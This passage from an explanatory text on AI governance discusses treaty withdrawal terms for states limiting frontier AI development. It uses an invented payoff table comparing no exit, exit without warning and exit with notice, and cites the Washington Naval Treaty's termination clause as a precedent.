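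Finke would let a state leave with only four months' notice. He imagines an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake members that were still waiting to leave. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he wouldn't include a right to withdraw.

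Exit terms can both attract members and drive them away. In this invented example, two countries each have a 30% chance of later deciding that the agreement was a mistake, and each gains 2 if both stay and neither regrets joining. The table shows the outcomes under three exit rules.

| Exit rule | Result for a country that changes its mind | Result for a partner left behind | Expected value of joining |
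|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | −5 | No partner can leave | −0.10 |
| Exit without warning | −1 | −4 | −0.16 |
| Exit with notice | −1.5 | −2 | 0.11 |

Neither country will join an agreement that it can't leave or that its partner can leave without warning, because being trapped or left behind would do it too much harm. Requiring notice before withdrawal makes leaving slightly worse for the country that goes but much less dangerous for the one that stays, so joining becomes worthwhile for both. This works only if the departing country keeps complying during the notice period, so inspections have to continue until it leaves.

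A country that leaves the treaty lawfully can still gain a head start. Because it hasn't breached the treaty, the others may have to give their own notice before they can resume AI development. If they take a month to decide, they will be free of the treaty a month after their rival.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided this problem by allowing any party to end the treaty for all of them after a minimum term, with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired for everyone at the end of 1936. A similar clause in an AI treaty would release the United States and China on the same day if either decided to leave. Drafters could restrict the clause to those two countries, so that a departure by a state with no frontier AI wouldn't end the limits for everyone else.
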